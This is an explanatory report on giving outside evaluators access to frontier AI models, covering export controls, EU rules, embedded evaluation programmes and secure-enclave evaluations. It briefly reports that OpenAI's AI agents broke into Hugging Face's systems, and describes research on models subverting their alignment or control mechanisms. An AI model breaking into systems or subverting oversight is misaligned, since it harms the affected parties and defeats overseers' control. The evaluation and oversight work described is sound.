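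A British evaluator has a similar problem with its own staff, because passing controlled technology to an employee from a third country is a "deemed reexport". The EAR exempt some of these releases, including certain releases to permanent employees who are nationals only of listed allied countries. A contract researcher counts as a permanent employee only under strict conditions, including working full time and exclusively for the evaluator. The specialists whom many evaluators borrow part time would not qualify.

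These rules have traditionally not covered remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS did not treat it as an export when foreigners used software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary API access to a model fits this description. In November 2026 BIS narrowed this position for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so the change does not apply to most evaluators.

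### The controls on weights since 2025

Since 19 November 2026, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have had no separate licence requirement for model weights. The United States had introduced one in January 2025 as part of a rule on the spread of AI chips and models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also use a licence exception for most destinations.

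By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the example model would have crossed the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. The control also covered fine-tuned and compressed versions of weights produced abroad on American chips.

The government never enforced this rule. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found the text still in the regulations more than a year later. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the classification for weights. Older copies of the regulations, and legal advice based on them, still include that classification.

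The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 did not depend on that classification. On 12 June the department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered access by any foreign person worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that it applied to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that evening.

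Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. A third letter on 30 June removed the licence requirement, including for deemed exports (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A 42-day evaluation that began on 12 June could have lost 18 days, even if all its staff were American.

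The order went further than the traditional position on remote use, because most of the people it cut off had never been able to download anything. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised legal questions about whether the government can control who uses a model. The letters do not settle those questions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government never published the letters and that they reportedly relied on existing controls for military-intelligence uses. The repeal in November left those controls in place, so the Commerce Department could try to use them the same way again.

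### Encrypted files and the keys to them

One part of the EAR already treats a file that nobody can read differently from a file that somebody can. Under section 734.18, reproduced in BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. The data must stay encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within its own country, to the intended recipient or the recipient's equivalent boundary. No third party may receive the means of decryption.
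- The encryption uses modules that comply with the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management that follows current federal guidance, or uses something equally effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China. Data passing through such a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

Under the same section, being able to access the encrypted data is not a release or an export. Section 734.19 covers "access information", which BIS (2016) defines to include decryption keys and passwords. If sending the readable technology would need authorisation, so does sending the key, provided the sender knows that this would result in an unauthorised release. A developer that sends a key so that an evaluator can read the weights knows this.

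Suppose the government has again imposed a licence requirement on the example model, and the American developer wants to send it to an evaluator in London. The table applies the two sections to each step, assuming the weights count as technology or software.

| Step | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The developer sends the encrypted 800 GB file to London | No, if it meets all four conditions |
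| The evaluator's storage makes three encrypted replicas and a backup | No, on the same conditions |
| The developer sends the 32-byte key so that the evaluator can read the weights | Yes |
| A cloud company that stores the file also receives the key | The exemption no longer applies, so sending the file needs a licence too |
| The evaluator deliberately keeps its backup in an arms-embargoed country | Yes, even if the backup stays encrypted |

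A no-copy clause would count the replicas and the backup as breaches but would not mention the key. The export rules depend on who can read the copies and where they are, not on how many there are, which is closer to what a developer worries about. The rules do this in a few paragraphs, and a contract could borrow the approach even for an evaluation that needs no export licence.

The rules do not limit what an authorised recipient does with readable weights or set a date for deleting anything, so a contract would have to do both. They also do not mention secure enclaves. If a key goes only to an enclave in London that no person can look inside, the developer could argue that nobody has inspected the weights and so no release has taken place. BIS could answer that readable weights now exist in Britain, which is an export in the ordinary sense. A developer relying on the first argument should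 get a ruling from BIS before sending the key.

### What European law says about evaluators' access

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice published in 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused that July. Signatories commit to using independent external evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

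The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or a release decision that depends on the result. Because the code does not specify what each standard means, a developer offering only prompts and an evaluator asking for activations could both call their position appropriate.

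The code also does not entitle an evaluator to a copy of the weights. For testing after release, a developer can comply by providing access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies, or by releasing the weights publicly.

Article 92 of the AI Act is binding, but it gives powers only to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An outside evaluator could get compulsory access as one of these experts, but not on its own initiative. The article does not mention weights, and it leaves the detailed arrangements, including how experts take part, to implementing rules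 that the Commission must adopt. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Voluntary access in the United States and Britain

No general federal law in the United States gives external evaluators a right to test a model. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third parties took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any. The federal government's pre-release review is also officially voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary it is in practice, since Anthropic had given officials an early look at its model and worked with them on its risks shortly before the June order. Any pressure this puts on developers helps the government get access, but not external evaluators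 such as METR or Apollo Research.

Britain's AI Security Institute also needs developers' agreement to get access to their models, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1. Ticong reports that the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was otherwise available only to selected American organisations, and that neither Anthropic nor the institute has disclosed whether the institute will receive Mythos 5.1 later.

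## Letting evaluators work inside the developer's systems

In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators test the weights in the developer's offices, on its computers and through its accounts, so the developer doesn't have to hand the weights over. Running the model still creates the storage replicas, cached files and backups that a no-copy clause would forbid, but the developer already makes such copies routinely on its own systems, and makes these there too.

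The developer gives each evaluator a company laptop and a named account so that its logs show who did what. Each account has only the permissions that the evaluation requires, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. In the running example, a researcher's account could send prompts, start a probing run and read the results. A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, would open the 800 GB file and load it onto the accelerators. The researcher would not need permission to open that file, and the logs would record any attempt. For documents too sensitive for a company laptop, the developer can add a supervised room where people can read them but take nothing away.

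### Source-code inspection in patent cases

A company that sues a rival over a software patent often needs to read the rival's source code, which the rival has good reason not to send. American courts handle this with protective orders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* is a template that the parties can adapt. Under its optional section on source code, the owner puts the code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other computers, in a secured room that is normally at its lawyers' office. The other side's reviewers can read and search the code during business hours, but they may not copy or transfer any of it onto recordable media. The owner may watch them, but only to check that nobody records or transmits the code.

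Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that they reasonably need for court filings, expert reports or testimony, but not just to read it somewhere more convenient. The owner numbers the pages, and the reviewers' side must lock them away, not scan them, and keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

Apple obtained even tighter terms in a 2013 case, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. Reviewers had to use an encrypted computer that Apple supplied, even for their notes. They could not use mobile phones or other recording devices during the review, though Apple promised them a landline. A year later, Apple asked another California court to presume that printing more than 30 pages was excessive, and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014)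 reports that the court rejected both limits as arbitrary and kept the "reasonably necessary" standard. That standard is as vague as the "necessary" copies in a repaired no-copy clause, but the vagueness matters less here because the owner sees every request before a page leaves the room, and a judge can rule on any the owner disputes.

A ban on copying can work under these conditions because the owner controls the computer the reviewers use. Opening the code still copies it from disk into memory, but the owner consents to that copy, and it stays on the owner's computer in the owner's room. A reviewer could break the ban only by a deliberate act, such as plugging in a drive. Honest reviewers can therefore comply, and the owner has a fair chance of catching anyone who doesn't.

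This room is harder to use for weights. Unlike source code, weights can't be understood by reading them, so evaluators have to run the model. The example model needs eight accelerators, and its evaluators need test software, datasets and storage for results. A section of the developer's network with no open route out therefore has to replace the isolated computer, and it is much harder to monitor than one desk.

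The order also controls who may see the code. Before an expert sees it, the owner receives the expert's name, CV and current employer, and the names of everyone who has paid for the expert's work in the field over the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object, and the two sides have seven more to discuss the objection. This procedure could take up half of a six-week evaluation unless the parties completed it beforehand. An optional clause bars anyone who has seen the code from helping to write patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

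### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

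Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it intends to share details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR has also had to separate the embedded team from the rest of its staff. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

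METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic has also brought in Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

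### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's programme began a month later, on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The conflict rules include disclosure and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally keeps people from certain work for a time after an assignment ends, much as the two-year patent bar does.

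Depending on the evaluation, assessors can receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and records from monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's list in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. What each organisation receives varies a good deal.

Apollo Research's placement at OpenAI is the longest with a published length. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team can examine relevant code and datasets, read the model's reasoning and rewards from training runs, and query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models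 and periods. It also chooses which employees the team may interview, though Apollo Research can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, the team must inform the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, the same length of time as the example evaluation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. The team can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves each team member after security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest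 checks. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused. It says these terms are "not comparable" to employee-like access.

METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, since OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for the findings.

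### Can embedded evaluators open the weights file?

Neither company's published terms make clear whether an embedded evaluator can open a weights file or only run the model. OpenAI's list includes "model checkpoints", which could mean the files themselves, since a checkpoint is a set of weights. The more detailed descriptions suggest that evaluators only run the model and collect its answers. OpenAI's plan for METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, refers to "sampling relevant checkpoints", and Apollo Research sends queries to them. Goodfire also needs activations, but an interface could supply those without the file.

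At Anthropic, METR has the same access as the risk assessment teams, but it is unclear whether those teams can open the weights file. METR's access excludes the model's architecture, which suggests that METR cannot open the file. A weights file normally lists the name and dimensions of every table in the model, so opening it would reveal much of the architecture.

The same exclusion could also hinder activation probing. Recording activations at even one layer reveals the model's width, which is part of the architecture. Anthropic could share that detail under its case-by-case procedure, or run the probe itself and return only the score. If an agreement promises "employee-like access" without listing permissions, the parties have to discover these problems later. It would be better for the agreement to specify, for each account, whether the user can run the model, read its activations, change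 them or open the file.

### Who controls the findings

The main objection to embedded evaluation is that the developer chooses its evaluators, decides what they can see and reads their report before the public does. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but banks don't choose their examiners.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Another source told Reuters that the information a developer most wants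 to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Anthropic later became more flexible, and its published terms give METR more freedom than the early negotiations suggested.

The table compares the terms as Reuters, Infobae, Apollo Research and Transluce describe them.

| Programme and evaluator | Can the developer block the report? | What can it redact? | What can the evaluator tell the public about redactions? |
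|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes, because it must approve publication | Not announced | Not announced |
| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Some information | Whether it disputes them |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | No | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether they were justified, without revealing the content |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | No, but it can limit the use of staff interviews | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How they affect its conclusions |
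| OpenAI (Transluce) | Only results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The differences in the third column matter most. An evaluator can check a redaction against a category the parties defined in advance, but "other non-public information" could describe almost everything an outsider learns inside a company. Transluce's protection therefore depends on how reasonably OpenAI uses the term. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is also the last stage for disputes over access or redactions.

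Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, the team can publish what it learns in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, the team could check the logs. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but without independent evidence, the team needs OpenAI to confirm testimony against the company. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

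A patent reviewer also works in a room that the other side controls, but can appeal to a judge. Under the Northern District's order, a party that wants to keep challenged material confidential bears the burden of persuasion and must ask the court within 21 days at most to uphold its claim, or lose the protection. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* goes further by placing the computer with an independent escrow agent, whose fees the two sides share. Neither AI programme has announced a comparable neutral host or outside arbiter. An evaluator who loses an argument over a redaction can complain publicly, but without disclosing the redacted material.

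Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that outside assessors get too little access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had by then fired Korbak, so he is not a neutral witness, but Transluce's description of its access supports the criticism.

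OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to interview employees who are not on the approved list, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, says they receive deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Anthropic, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also noted the lack of standards for what evaluators may see and how they should report it. But that lack does not explain why a company that promised employee-like access should start with less. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo Research considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent evaluation.

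In a separate study of Anthropic, METR was able to publish an unwelcome conclusion, but not all the evidence for it. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff, and in November it reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's development was speeding up. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions kept METR from sharing more detailed estimates. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. This is only one case, and it is weak evidence of what a developer might do with a finding that threatened a product launch.

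Evaluators can tell readers about such gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement reveals none of a developer's secrets, and a contract can guarantee the evaluator's right to publish one or to explain why it cannot.

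A developer can also exert control by delaying publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but the agreement should set a date after which the evaluator can publish even if the developer hasn't finished the fix.

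Money can also compromise independence. METR does not accept payment for evaluations, and Transluce accepts none for its pilot, although both use computing resources that developers provide. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Less than a month later, Anthropic listed financial independence from the developer among the conditions that evaluators should meet, which makes the arrangement with Accenture look like a stopgap.

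### Where this arrangement works and where it fails

Working inside the developer's systems suits evaluations that need more than the finished model. An evaluator who wants to know whether training rewarded deception has to see checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and to question the people who built them. Evaluators can also probe, steer and fine-tune the model if their accounts allow it. When the evaluation ends, the developer closes the accounts and collects the laptops, and there are no copies to trace on outside backup systems.

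Working inside the developer's systems is a poor fit for a secret benchmark, because the questions pass through the developer's machines. Its staff could read them there, deliberately or while checking the logs for something else. A secure enclave can address this. An embedded evaluator also has to trust that the model behind an account is the one the developer intends to release. Without access to the model file, the evaluator can't compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the released version.

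Restrictions on tools can limit what evaluators are able to test. Transluce may bring some of its own tools and tests, but outside software usually has to pass a security review before it runs on a company's network. If approval takes two weeks in the example, the evaluators lose a third of their time. Before they arrive, they should agree with the developer on a list of tools and on what happens if the developer rejects one.

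Short visits create similar problems, because evaluators gain little from broad access if they don't have time to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit first had only two days at OpenAI, though further invitations brought the total to six, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

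The remaining risk is that evaluators will remember confidential information. An embedded researcher who cannot download the weights may still learn which training method worked, and a rival would pay well for that. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having developers' employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation conflicts with METR's proposal that evaluators should be able to interview staff in private, because an employee is less likely to describe a safety failure in front of a company observer. The patent order suggests a compromise in which the developer could watch for unauthorised copying but stay out of interviews, and the contract could forbid the developer to use access logs for anything except security.

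A ban on working for rivals should cover individuals, not whole organisations. METR is embedded at Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI, so a ban on the whole organisation would force it to choose between them. It would also prevent comparisons such as METR's study of four developers. Separating the embedded team from other METR staff, as Anthropic does, is more practical. A cooling-off period could be equally narrow, barring a researcher from work on a rival's model training for a fixed time while allowing safety evaluations elsewhere. The researcher would still have the knowledge, but less opportunity to use it.

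## Running the evaluation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave, whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, can run the evaluator's questions on the developer's weights without showing either side the other's material. Without an enclave, an embedded evaluator cannot hide its questions from the developer, and an evaluator that receives the weights puts them at risk.

### Secrets on both sides

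Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Write M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. P_M is the information the owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to withhold. In the running example, the 800 GB file is in the first overlap if the evaluator insists on running the model. The questions are in the second if the owner runs it, because its servers must process the questions to produce answers.

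Evaluators keep questions private partly because a model that has trained on them may score well from memory. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

Evaluators usually protect their test questions with a contract in which the developer promises not to log them, but they have no good way to check that the developer complies. The developer's API receives every question in readable form, and a debugging log could save it by accident. If a later model does suspiciously well, the cause could be a leak or ordinary progress. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of the 31 models it examined. They also cite later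 work in which contamination inflated scores more for larger models. The 2024 study looked at public benchmarks, so although it shows that test questions easily end up in training data, it doesn't show that developers break no-logging promises.

### How the hardware hides data

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory and destroys it when the enclave stops.

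According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor decrypts data as it reads them from memory, works on them in isolation from other programs, and encrypts the results before writing them back. Anyone inspecting the memory from outside would find only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

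A large model runs mostly on accelerators, which are separate chips, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has built-in support for this. In the arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "two TEEs", an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts them in its private memory and switches off debugging features, such as memory dumps, that could reveal them.

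In an enclave, most of the ten full copies counted earlier would matter much less, because the storage replicas, the snapshot and the backup would hold only an encrypted file, which is useless without the key. Readable weights would exist only inside the enclave and the accelerators, and would disappear at shutdown.

### Checking the software before sending anything

Encrypted memory would not protect the evaluator's questions if a program inside the enclave sent them to the developer. Both sides therefore need to know which software is running before they send it anything secret, and attestation provides this information.

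When the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The hashes, which engineers call measurements, run from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. The chip signs the complete set to produce an attestation report.

Each party independently verifies the report's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, since otherwise somebody could replay an old report. The report includes a public key that the enclave created at startup, which a party can use to encrypt its data so that only this enclave can read it.

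A matching measurement shows that the enclave is running the expected software, but someone still has to establish that this software is safe. The parties can read its source code, but the enclave runs a compiled version, which could differ. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file with the same hash, so the evaluator can compile the program on its own computer and compare the hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that without a reproducible build, a party that controls the build could add a function that reveals the other's data.

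The report also doesn't cover changes made after the measurement. Trask and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in remotely and alters the program once the enclave has sent its report. The operating system inside an enclave therefore has to disable remote login, along with the keyboard, mouse and screen.

### Releasing the key

The developer can leave the encrypted 800 GB file in ordinary cloud storage and keep the decryption key in a key management service, which stores keys and controls their use. When the enclave needs the weights, it sends the service its attestation report. If the measurements match, the service encrypts the key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Otherwise, the weights stay unreadable. NVIDIA notes that this check typically happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests.

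The key service is itself a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could change the policy and decrypt the weights.
- A service on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, though the developer then has to build it securely and teach it to check attestation reports correctly.
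- A service inside the enclave means the key never leaves protected memory. It is difficult to engineer, but RAND's recommendations for weights that well-resourced states might try to steal effectively require it.

They also recommend logging every use of the key and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline except when the enclave needs it. During a six-week evaluation, for example, the developer could connect the service only at agreed start times.

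### Approving code that contains secrets

Reading the whole program is the simplest way for both sides to agree on it, but the developer's code for running the model may reveal the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts, provided the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The other side still doesn't know what the hidden code calculates, but knows it can't send the result anywhere.

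Their procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined. Applied to the running example, it works as follows:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents a machine and starts the enclave.
2. Both request an attestation report and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or questions for the other to write code against.
4. The developer uploads the weights and its code, and the evaluator uploads the questions and its code, with any redactions.
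5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the evaluation and sends the results to whichever party the two agreed on beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

Attestation does not show whether an approved program returns too much information, so the parties also need rules on what results may leave the enclave. The host's only special power is to switch the enclave off. A developer that hosts it could stop a test that was going badly, but the evaluator would know that the test had been stopped.

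### Whom each side still has to trust

An enclave reduces the number of people who must be trusted, but not to zero. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider could break the enclave's guarantee only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer. The table shows what each side must still take on trust.

| Trusted party | What the developer needs from it | What the evaluator needs from it |
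|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers | Signing keys that stay secret, and sound hardware and low-level software | The same |
| Cloud provider | No tampering with the machine | The same, which is harder to rely on if the provider belongs to the developer |
| Whoever builds the enclave's software | No hidden route out for the weights | No hidden route out for the questions |
| Whoever verifies the attestation report | An honest check before the key goes out | An honest check before the questions go in |
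| The other side | Use of the results only as agreed | The same model that the developer intends to release |

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of a chip's software, because the manufacturer keeps the source code closed. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable because every customer gets identical software, which makes it hard to target any one of them. An evaluator can also set a minimum version and reject anything older.

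Like an embedded evaluator, an evaluator using an enclave has to trust that the developer will release the version that was tested. The enclave can help by recording a hash of the weights with the signed results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs benchmarks in an enclave and publishes the attested results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are talking to the model that passed. Users can make this check only if the released model also runs on hardware that can attest to its weights.

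### The Gemini pilot

An early trial of the procedure, in 2024, used no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the model.

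The 2026 pilot put both sides' confidential material into an enclave. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", though Flash Lite is the small, inexpensive line in Google's Gemini family. AVERI evaluated the model using a reserve set of questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

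The enclave ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 accelerator with 80 GB of memory. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave, where its model server answered AVERI's questions. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test on the same model, with private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

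Trask and colleagues don't publish the model's scores or the number of questions, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. They also admit three gaps in the protection.

The largest gap is that AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against an approved list. To limit hidden code to approved functions, Google would have had to run Gemini entirely on functions from open-source libraries. The project judged that this would take too much engineering, so some of Google's own functions remained. AVERI knew about the gap and accepted the set-up.

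AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm its hash. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys as inputs, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file.

Finally, the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, and Google also supplied the model and owned the cloud. The usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud provider having little reason to spy on its customers, but here the provider was the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from.

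All three gaps weaken the protection for the questions more than the protection for the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot that August, overstated the protection by saying the company could "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stayed private. An evaluator in AVERI's position still had to trust Google not to include a hidden way to send the questions out in code that only Google could read. The pilot protects better against accidental leaks than deliberate ones. Questions that never enter Google's ordinary systems in readable form are unlikely to end up in a log and then in the next model's training data, which is the more common worry about benchmarks.

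### Probing and steering inside an enclave

The Gemini pilot was a black-box test because AVERI needed only the model's answers. To probe or steer activations, evaluators need a way to reach the model's internal states without exposing the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how to give outsiders such access securely. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since developed a more detailed design.

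*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out this design. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator reaches it through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface". In the version that McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe, an evaluator can do four things:

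- record activations
- steer the model by changing them
- see which of the model's specialised sub-networks, or experts, handle each token
- calculate input gradients, which measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output

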